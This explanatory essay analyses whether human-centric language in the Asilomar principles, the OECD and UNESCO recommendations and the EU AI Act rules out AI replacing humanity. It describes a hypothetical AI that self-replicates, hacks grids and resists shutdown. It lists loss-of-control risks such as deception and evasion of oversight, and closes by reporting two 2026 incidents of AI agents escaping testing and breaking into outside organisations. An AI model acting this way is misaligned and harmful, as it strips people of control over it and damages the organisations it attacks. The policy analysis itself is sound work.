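# Human-centric language in AI law and international principles: does it rule out AI replacing humanity?

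## What the four texts say, and what replacing humanity would mean

Governments and international bodies use the term "human-centric AI" for artificial intelligence that serves people and respects their rights and dignity. Writers on AI policy often cite four documents as proof that the rules for AI already put humans first. The oldest is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference in California, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, issued its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) after its member states adopted it in November 2021. The European Parliament and Council's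 *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the European Union's main law on AI. All four refer to human or fundamental rights. Whether this language rules out AI replacing humanity is less clear, and depends on what replacement would mean.

### Three forms of succession

Succession means that AI systems take humanity's place in running the world, so that they govern, own and decide. Humans might die out, but the term also covers a future in which they live on in comfort under AI rule.

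A takeover is succession against human will. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its data centres. The system copies itself onto outside servers, breaks into power grids and military networks, and blocks every attempt to switch it off. Nobody agreed to this. Humans have also lost control in the strict sense, because they can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the system.

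AI could displace people gradually, without an attack. A country's banks might let AI systems decide on loans, its ministries might let them draft budgets, and its courts might let them settle small claims. Each institution would have a reason, usually cost or speed, and could in principle reverse its decision. But after thirty years, hardly anyone could still do the work, the systems would mostly process one another's output, and the elected government would sign what it received. People would have agreed to every step without anyone deciding to hand the country over to AI.

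In a voluntary handover, somebody does decide. A parliament might amend the constitution to give an AI system permanent power to legislate and command the armed forces, because a majority believes the system will govern better than people do or deserves to inherit the world. The system need not deceive or force anyone. A small group or a head of government could also make the choice for citizens who never had a vote on it. A successionist, someone who thinks replacing humanity with AI would be acceptable or good, could openly defend such a handover.

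These cases differ in what humans agreed to, so a clause that plainly covers the hijacked power grid may not cover the loan decisions or the constitutional amendment.

### Where the EU's term came from

The European Commission, the EU's executive, placed people "at the centre of the development of AI" in its AI strategy of April 2018. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission published on 8 April 2019, spelled out the idea. It described AI as "not an end in itself" but a tool that has to serve people and increase their well-being. The Commission also wanted AI applications to "enhance people's abilities, not replace them". That phrase is about people's abilities, although it sounds close to a rule against AI succeeding humanity, and the lines around it deal with diversity, fundamental rights and access for people with disabilities. The Commission also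 had a commercial motive, since it expected its ethical approach to give European AI companies a competitive advantage.

The fuller definition comes from the Commission's high-level expert group on AI, which published a first draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018, received 511 sets of comments and delivered a revised version in March 2019. Krištofík (2026) quotes the full glossary entry in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The group defines a human-centric approach as one that strives to make human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems, through respect for fundamental rights. These rights share a foundation in human dignity, in which the human being has a "unique and inalienable moral status". Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the group describes this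 status as one "of primacy in the civil, political, economic and social fields".

Both adjectives matter for succession. No other kind of being shares a unique status, and in ordinary legal usage the holder of an inalienable status cannot give it away. But the definition applies these adjectives to moral status, which is different from holding power, although primacy in the political field comes close. The entry also covers the natural environment, other living beings in the "human ecosystem" and the flourishing of future generations. Krištofík reports that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, compared the glossaries in European and international policy documents and picked this definition as the most useful for policymaking. Krištofík himself criticises the experts for treating human primacy as an axiom and for giving other beings weight only so far as they sustain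 humans.

The Guidelines are not binding, but the Commission supported their seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which is human agency and oversight. It distinguished several degrees of oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the Commission thought in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". With a "human in command", people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and can decide not to use it at all.

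### The clauses, in order of date

The Asilomar Principles appeared in January 2017 without being adopted by any government. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers distilled a draft from existing reports and surveyed attendees before the conference. Small groups at the meeting then reworked the text, and a final survey measured support for each version of each principle. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants. The principles have since gathered 5,720 signatures, which create no legal duty. California's legislature later expressed support for them as "guiding values" in a resolution. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the resolution as enacted in November 2024.

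Under Principle 2, investment in AI should come with funding for research on open questions, including which values AI should align with and what "legal and ethical status" it should have. The participants thus left open the question of AI's status, on which the EU's experts took a position two years later. Under Principle 10, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Principle 11 calls for AI that is "compatible with ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity".

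Principle 16, "Human Control", bears most directly on succession. Under it, people should decide "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the objectives that the systems pursue should be "human-chosen". It sets no limit on how much they may delegate.

The last five principles appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Under Principle 21, catastrophic risks and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future) require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly raise their quality or number. Under Principle 23, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization".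 That phrase contrasts all humans with some humans and doesn't mention machines.

Signatories differed in how much the risks behind the long-term principles worried them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the institute he was "much more worried about job loss" than about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted safety researchers to assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and to prepare for that.

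The OECD Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than fifty experts from government, industry, trade unions, academia and civil society prepared it in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers meeting as the OECD Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 major economies welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and made broader revisions on 3 May 2024. The Recommendation is soft law, which means it is not legally binding. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments, with an expectation that adhering states "will do their best to implement them".

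In the preamble, the Council asks for stable policies that favour "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI", in a sentence that also covers research and economic incentives to innovate. Paragraph 1.1 sets the goal as "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet" and gives "augmenting human capabilities" as an example. Under paragraph 1.2(a), "AI actors", the OECD's term for people and organisations with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, should respect the rule of law, human rights and "democratic and human-centred values". These include dignity, "autonomy of individuals", privacy and labour rights. Paragraph 1.2(b) lists "capacity for human agency and oversight" among the safeguards.

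Paragraph 1.4(b) is the closest the OECD text comes to a rule about control. Its override wording, which ministers added in 2024, calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The clause does not specify who does the overriding, but an explanatory note that the OECD prints before the legal text adds "by human interaction".

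UNESCO's member states adopted a far more detailed Recommendation at the agency's General Conference in Paris on 23 November 2021. This too is soft law, which states apply "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO offers it to societies as "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". In paragraph 2(c), UNESCO warns that AI may eventually call into question people's "special sense of experience and agency", a worry that does not appear in the OECD text.

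One objective in paragraph 8(c) is "to safeguard the interests of present and future generations". Paragraph 14 begins, "No human being or human community should be harmed or subordinated". This covers physical, economic, social, political, cultural and mental subordination in every phase of an AI system's life cycle. Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" when a decision's effect is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or when life and death may be at stake.

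Under paragraph 35, in the section on human oversight, states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life cycle can always rest with a physical person or an existing legal entity. Oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as supervision by individuals. Under paragraph 36, humans will sometimes rely on AI because it works well, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans", and an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". As a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI. Under paragraph 68, states making laws on AI should take into account that ultimate responsibility must lie with natural persons or legal persons, such as companies, and that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". Without legal personality, an AI system could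 not own property or hold office in its own name.

Of the four texts, only the AI Act is binding law. According to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, the Parliament endorsed the agreed text on 13 March 2024 and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, did so on 21 May. Both institutions signed it on 13 June. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first chapter has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards. Although the Act is binding as a whole, not every line imposes a duty. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain the law, and a purpose clause states its aims.

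Article 1(1) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, sets out the law's purpose. The first aim is to improve the EU's internal market. The others are to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. "Human-centric" therefore describes a kind of AI whose use the EU wants to spread.

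Recital 6 is more emphatic. It states that, as a prerequisite, "AI should be a human-centric technology" and should serve as "a tool for people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. The lawmakers took this almost word for word from the Commission's 2019 communication, but left out the remark that AI is not an end in itself. In recital 7 they added that the rules for high-risk AI systems should take the expert group's Guidelines into account, which links the Act to the glossary and its phrase "unique and inalienable moral status".

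| Text | Legal status | Uses of the term | Strongest statement of principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Private principles, open for signature | None | Principle 16: humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" |
| OECD Recommendation, May 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | Soft law | 2 | 1.4(b): means to override, repair or decommission harmful systems |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | Soft law | 1 | Paragraph 36: AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility" |
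| EU AI Act, June 2024 | Binding regulation | At least 4 | Recital 6: AI as "a tool for people" |

The term "human-centric" is rare in all four texts. The Asilomar principles, which have the plainest language about human control, don't use it at all. UNESCO uses it once, in paragraph 63, about AI in the courts. The OECD uses it twice, as the "human-centric approach" of the preamble and the "human-centred values" of paragraph 1.2(a). In the AI Act it appears in recitals 1, 6 and 8 and in Article 1(1), which doesn't define it. Krištofík notes that the mention in Article 1 is the last, so no later article uses the word to state a duty. The European Parliament and Council still use the term. The first recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, refers to "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

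## Do the words rule out succession? Two readings

No author seems to have argued in full that the four texts forbid succession, so anyone who wants this strong reading has to assemble it from the clauses. Mind Matters (2021), a commentary site, comes closest, but only for one clause. Its writer thought Asilomar Principle 16 was meant to stop AI systems from choosing their own goals. That would seem to answer the fear of machines "enslaving humans and ruling the world", but the writer doubted that the principle was enough and thought that only absolute limits on power work.

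### The best case for a ban

The argument that the words rule out succession starts with recital 6 of the AI Act, where the EU's lawmakers call AI "a tool for people". A tool has an owner and a use, and it can't inherit from its owner or hold office. People governed by AI systems would no longer be using them as tools. On this view, the lawmakers didn't need to ban succession explicitly, because an AI that had replaced humanity would no longer be the kind of technology they set out to promote.

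UNESCO's clauses have the most content. Paragraph 14 rules out the political and economic subordination of people. If AI systems govern, own and decide, people are subordinate to them in both ways, however comfortably they live. In paragraph 24, UNESCO also asks that AI not undermine people's "freedom and autonomous decision-making" or threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and nature. Other paragraphs give humans the final say over irreversible decisions (26), keep ultimate responsibility with humans (36) and reject legal personality for AI systems (68). Together, these clauses leave little room for succession, because an AI system could not own the economy in its own name or make irreversible decisions by itself.

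Asilomar Principle 23 also supports the reading that the words rule out succession, since it allows superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity". A superintelligence that exists for humanity's benefit resembles a trustee, and a trustee who keeps the estate has broken the trust. The EU's expert group used the strongest wording, calling the moral status of human beings "inalienable". If people can't give that status away, their agreement to a handover would not be valid.

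### The consent gap

Most of these clauses establish who decides but don't limit what they may decide. A rule that only humans may hand power to AI systems doesn't stop humans from handing it over, just as a rule that only the owner may sell a house doesn't stop the owner from selling it.

Asilomar Principle 16 leaves the most room for succession. Under it, humans choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, and they could vote to delegate the whole of government. The objectives must be human-chosen, but humans could choose "govern us well" or "build something better than us and let it take over".

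Some researchers saw the difficulty in the principle's first year, when Conn (2017) interviewed them for the Future of Life Institute article *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, said "it's not clear what it would mean to violate that rule", because a human has in some sense delegated every decision that a machine makes. He liked the spirit of the principle, which he took to be that a person either makes each decision or specifically assigns it to the machine, but he doubted that this would work for flexible, open-ended systems. An employer who asks someone to solve a problem doesn't add that they mustn't murder anybody on the way, and Greene asked how anyone could delegate something to such a system "without delegating everything". If he is right, a narrow delegation can widen without any further human choice. John Havens, who directed an initiative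 on the ethics of autonomous systems at the engineering association IEEE, thought humans should stay in the loop until systems had shown that leaving them out was usually beneficial, which means human control could be temporary.

UNESCO's paragraph 36 is harder to reconcile with succession. It leaves to humans "the decision to cede control in limited contexts", which has two possible meanings. It may mean that people may cede control only in limited contexts, which would rule out handing over the government of a country. Or it may describe what people already do, which is hand over narrow tasks, and add that the choice is theirs. The grammar slightly favours the second reading, since the sentence has no "only". The rest of the paragraph favours the first, because UNESCO adds that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. But responsibility is not the same as power, since a parliament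 that appointed an AI ruler would remain responsible for the appointment even after it could no longer reverse it.

The consent gap is narrower in paragraph 26 of UNESCO's text than in the Asilomar principles. Under paragraph 26, humans must make irreversible decisions, including the decision to hand over power permanently. A referendum would meet that requirement for the handover itself, but not for every irreversible decision the AI government would face afterwards, such as whether to go to war or to flood an inhabited valley for a dam. A state that followed the paragraph could delegate a great deal, but a human would have to make any decision that could not be undone.

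The argument from tools is weaker. Legal ownership doesn't determine who makes the decisions, so an AI system could run a ministry that owns it. Recital 6 also states what AI should be, and a later parliament could take a different view. The Asilomar Principles don't settle the matter, since Principle 2 leaves AI's legal and ethical status open.

The comparison with a trustee fails for a different reason. The purpose of a trust is to give trustees power over property that beneficiaries usually don't have. A superintelligence that governed everyone kindly, according to widely shared ideals, could satisfy the exact wording of Principle 23.

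### Takeover, gradual displacement and handover

Under both readings, a takeover violates the principles. The hijacked data centre in the earlier example violates Asilomar 16 because nobody chose to delegate anything to it, and it subordinates people in the plainest sense of UNESCO's paragraph 14. The override mechanisms in the OECD's paragraph 1.4(b) are meant for systems that behave this way. A defender of the weak reading can accept all of this, because the consent gap exists only where humans have consented.

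The clauses handle gradual displacement poorly because they apply to one decision at a time. Each bank in the example chose to let an AI system decide on loans, as Asilomar 16 allows. Each loan decision is reversible, so paragraph 26 rarely applies. Lending, budget drafting and small claims are each a limited context, and no clause in the four texts requires anyone to consider them together.

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who had wanted researchers to prepare for maximally capable AI, told Conn in 2017 that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines". He said AI made more than 85% of stock trades and also ran power plants, electricity grids and traffic lights, often too fast for people to intervene. No one had voted on this overall transfer of control, but Yampolskiy thought people would accept it as long as the machines made the decisions people would have made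 with enough time and intelligence.

Some clauses that support the strong reading do address the total effect of AI. Paragraph 14 of the UNESCO text covers economic and political subordination in any phase of an AI system's life, no matter who causes it. UNESCO also treats the use of AI as optional in paragraph 20, and in the preamble it respects the wish of some people "not to take part in all technological developments". Someone who cannot get a loan or a court hearing without an AI system has lost that option. Under Asilomar Principle 17, published by the Future of Life Institute, the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert" the civic processes on which a society's health depends.

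The end of the process conflicts with these clauses, but they don't specify the step at which a bank or a ministry should stop. Principle 17 also assumes that somebody controls the AI, and in the displaced country nobody really does. Human supervision may not help much either. Havens pointed to research in which people stopped paying attention to a system that rarely failed, such as a self-driving car, and then struggled to refocus when it did. An official who has approved ten thousand sound decisions may have much the same problem.

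The two readings disagree most about a voluntary handover. Asilomar 16 permits one, but it refers only to "humans" and doesn't specify which humans must agree. A president who handed the state to an AI system without asking anyone would be a human choosing how to delegate. The OECD's reference to democratic values excludes such a handover, but its implications for one that a majority has approved are less clear.

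UNESCO's text creates more obstacles. An AI head of state would need some legal standing of its own, which paragraph 68 denies it, although a handover could avoid this by keeping a human figurehead who signs whatever the system proposes. Paragraph 14 protects every "human being" and every "human community" from subordination, including people who voted against the handover. Nobody calls voters subordinated because they live under a government they voted against, but those voters can win next time. Under permanent AI rule they can't, which seems a good reason to call them subordinated. On balance, UNESCO's Recommendation rules out a permanent and complete handover, as far as a voluntary text can, but not a very large delegation that people can take back.

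### Future generations and inviolable dignity

A parliament can act for its voters, but it can't consult people who haven't been born, and a permanent handover would bind them too. UNESCO's objective in paragraph 8(c), to safeguard "the interests of present and future generations", addresses this consent gap only weakly when taken alone. A parliament that believed in AI rule would argue that the handover served future generations by making them healthier, richer and better governed. A duty to protect the interests of future generations also doesn't clearly include a duty to ensure that they exist.

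UNESCO's preamble notes a more direct text, its own *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997). Article 2 calls for future generations to have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems. Under Article 3, people alive today should strive to maintain and perpetuate humankind. A permanent handover would take away the choice that Article 2 protects, and one that ended in extinction would also contradict Article 3. This may be the best textual objection to voluntary succession, but it rests on a non-binding text that is only mentioned in the preamble of another non-binding text.

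Dignity might close the gap more directly. In paragraph 13 UNESCO calls it "inviolable and inherent", and courts have sometimes protected dignity against a person's own wishes. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's power to ban "dwarf-tossing", although the man being thrown had agreed to it and earned his living that way. By the same reasoning, a majority's consent might not justify AI rule.

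This only works if being governed by an AI violates dignity. Paragraph 13 connects dignity with "the intrinsic and equal worth of each individual human being", regardless of race, gender, religion and other grounds, so the equality it describes is among humans. An AI government that treated every citizen as equally valuable could respect that equality better than many human governments have. UNESCO also lets individuals and groups define "quality of life" for themselves, as long as their definition violates neither rights nor dignity, so a community that preferred to live under AI guidance would have some support in the text.

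Ordinary political rights are a firmer basis for the objection. UNESCO's preamble refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which makes the will of the people, expressed in periodic and genuine elections, the basis of government authority. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which UNESCO also lists, gives citizens the right to vote in such elections and binds the states that have ratified it. Permanent rule by an AI system that voters can't remove conflicts with both. Neither instrument was written with machines in mind, and a hereditary dictator would conflict with them too. They also offer little protection against gradual displacement, since elections would continue.

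### What the drafters had in mind

The wording leaves some of these questions open, so the drafters' intentions matter. Because the Asilomar principles needed 90% agreement, the drafters looked for wording that nearly everyone could accept, even if their aims differed. Gizmodo reported that discussions were often contentious, and according to the Future of Life Institute, the small groups produced several competing versions of some principles.

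Their aims did differ. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a well-known successionist, and the organisers had heard him express these views two years earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk on the morning of 3 January 2015. In his slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton said that AIs "will not all be under our control" and that conventional humans would inevitably be "less important". He recommended sharing power with them, which is less than full replacement. He went further in the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, where he suggested seeing AI as an "inevitable next big step" in how the universe develops. He thought that on this view people should embrace it with courage and pride.

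Sutton was at Asilomar, and Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, names him in the conference photograph, but attendance doesn't show that he signed the principles or how he voted in the survey. He could have accepted Principle 16 without contradicting himself. Principle 10, under which AI should stay aligned with human values "throughout" its operation, would have been harder to reconcile with his views. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a conference session with Sutton in which one of the key questions was whether AI should be "forever aligned with human values".

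UNESCO's negotiations are better documented. The *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes talks among experts from 102 member states, who worked from a draft by 24 independent specialists. Between the two formal sessions, they spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. There was "strong consensus" for keeping the sentence that denies AI systems legal personality, in order to uphold human oversight and determination. This gives the strong reading some support, because the states saw legal personality for machines as a threat to human control. But Japan asked them to leave the question open, since there was no international consensus and the question might matter later. The states also disagreed over how paragraph 14 should describe harm to people and communities, and they eventually approved the original wording. Nothing in the rapporteur's account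 of that dispute suggests that they were thinking of subordination to machines.

The OECD's 2024 revision moved the phrase "human-centred values" from the heading of principle 1.2 into the paragraph beneath it, which does not weaken the principle. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) shows that the heading changed from "Human-centred values and fairness" to one about the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. In the 2019 version, the phrase appeared only in the heading, and the paragraph asked AI actors to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The revised paragraph includes "human-centred values" among the things they should respect. Menaf, in *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, also reads the change as encouragement to respect such values.

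Another edit to the same principle is more relevant to succession. As Giardini and Fritz note, it replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". "Determination" suggests that a human makes the decision, whereas a human can oversee a decision that a machine has made. But ministers also added the override clause in 1.4(b) in the same revision, so the text as a whole probably protects better against a takeover than it did before.

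The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the revision on the organisation's AI site, supports the weak reading. It says the principles deal with tangible risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD studies in other ways. It also says the OECD preferred terms like "human-centred values" to "ethics" because ethics varies between cultures and it wanted clear standards that people could act on. On that account, the term was not a statement about humanity's place in the world. A disclaimer says the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OECD or its members, so the post is evidence only of how people close to the work understood it.

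The EU's expert group on AI dropped a rule that would have come close to banning succession, according to one of its members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), published in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he writes that he worked on a list of "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. One of them concerned AI that people can no longer understand and control. By his account, members from industry and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the term "red lines", and the published guidelines mentioned only "critical concerns". This is one disappointed member's account, and the objections he reports were to red lines in general, so they don't show that anyone wanted uncontrollable AI. But a red line of this kind would have applied whether or not people had consented to losing control, so it would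 have covered a permanent handover as well as a takeover.

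## What the EU AI Act can enforce

The AI Act doesn't contain the red line that Metzinger wanted. Anyone who wants to use EU law to stop AI from replacing humanity has to rely on articles that lawmakers wrote for other problems, such as unfair loan decisions and unsafe products, and argue that the Act's "human-centric" purpose widens their scope.

### How courts use purposes and recitals

When the wording of an EU law leaves room for doubt, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, also considers the context and the law's objectives, which can decide a case. In *Google Spain* (2014), Google argued that EU data protection law didn't cover its search engine, because a company in California ran it and the Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The law applied to data processing "in the context of the activities" of an office in a member state. The Court ruled against Google, refusing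 to read that phrase narrowly because the law's objective was to protect people's fundamental rights effectively.

Objectives can't replace a missing rule, though. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital cannot justify reading a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording. Regulators therefore cannot enforce Recital 6, which describes AI as a tool for people.

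Although the purpose clause is an article, it doesn't require anyone to do anything. A company accused of undermining human-centric AI could also reply that the same sentence supports innovation and the internal market. Courts can use "human-centric" to choose between readings of another article that is ambiguous, but they can't hold a company liable under the purpose clause for building AI that isn't human-centric.

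### Dignity and life in the EU Charter

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal force as the EU treaties. Under Article 1, human dignity is inviolable and "must be respected and protected". Under Article 2, everyone has the right to life. The right to life matters if people die as AI replaces them, but not if they live comfortably under AI rule. A Charter case against a peaceful handover would therefore have to rest mainly on dignity.

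Article 51 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applies the Charter to the EU's institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. It doesn't mention companies. The EU Court of Justice has let workers rely on some Charter rights against private employers, as in *Bauer* (2018), which concerned paid annual leave. Using the Charter's right to dignity to stop a company from building an AI successor to humanity would be a much bigger step.

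So far, dignity has mostly helped public authorities defend bans they had already chosen. In *Omega* (2004), before the Charter became binding, the Court let the city of Bonn forbid a laser game in which willing players pretended to kill one another. It didn't require other countries to forbid the game.

EU lawmakers used dignity in a similar way in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 14 cites Article 1 of the Charter, among other rights, to justify new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Adults can still consent to intimate images of themselves. This is a problem for the argument that dignity forbids a handover to AI that people have agreed to, because here the lawmakers protected dignity by requiring consent.

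### Bans and human oversight

Article 5 contains the Act's outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and harmful manipulation. None of them concerns replacing people or giving public power to AI systems. The closest is the ban on manipulation, which covers AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to push people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. An AI system that tricked voters into approving a handover of public power to AI might violate this ban, but an honest campaign for the same handover would not.

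Article 14, the main rule on human oversight, applies only to high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Those overseeing a system must be able to override its output and stop the system. Recital 73 adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

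These rules would cover some of the institutions in the earlier example of gradual displacement. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so a bank that let AI decide on loans would need a system its staff could override. AI that helps judges interpret and apply the law is also high-risk, and recital 61 adds that final decision-making in court "must remain a human-driven activity". But budget drafting isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

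Even where Article 14 applies, it guarantees only that somebody can intervene. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but a bank whose trained and alert staff accepted every AI decision for thirty years would probably still comply.

### Powerful models and loss of control

The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, are more relevant to a takeover. Articles 51 and 52 require providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to notify the Commission. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. Articles 53 and 54 cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU.

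Article 55, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the safety duties. Providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour (adversarial testing). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack. Systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on public safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

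Unlike recital 6, recital 110 helps to interpret an existing duty, Article 55's requirement that providers deal with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission also lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address.

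Independent experts set out the details in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025), a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply. It defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, evasion of oversight and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

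Signatories must always assess this risk for their most capable models. They write a safety framework that defines levels of risk, measure the model's relevant capabilities and tendencies, and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time they release the model. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company's systems, the company has five days to send a first report. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens these requirements.

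The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it complies in another way. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only official European standards do, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

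### Armies, laboratories and in-house models

Several uses relevant to AI replacing humanity fall outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Omnibus left the main exclusions in place. Under Article 2(3), the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. An army could put an AI system in command of its weapons without breaching the Act. The exclusion refers to systems, however, so a company that also sold the underlying model on the civilian market would still have duties under Article 55.

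Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer can therefore do much of its riskiest work before the Act applies.

Whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally is less clear. According to recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise doesn't extend the exemption for purely internal use to such models. But both passages concern a provider that builds its model into a system that it then sells or puts into service. Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it commercially in the EU,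 which a company doesn't do if it only uses the model internally. If no article covers such a model, *Casa Fleischhandels* suggests that a recital alone can't cover it.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, a company that has started using a system in its daily business could no longer call that use testing. This makes sense for AI systems, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use in the EU. But the definition doesn't mention models, and Apollo accepts that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models used in-house.

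### Dates, fines and the first investigations

The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise companies were late. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

| Provision | Applies from | Maximum fine |
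|---|---|---|
| Article 5, first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Article 5, ban added by the Omnibus | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Articles 51 to 55, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 14, listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
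| Article 14, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

For large companies, the higher figure applies. The Commission can also now evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers could matter more to a rich developer than a fine, but the Commission's capacity is modest. Before they took effect, its AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to the news agency Agence Europe.

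The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then the AI Office had two real cases of AI acting outside human control to look into. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations.

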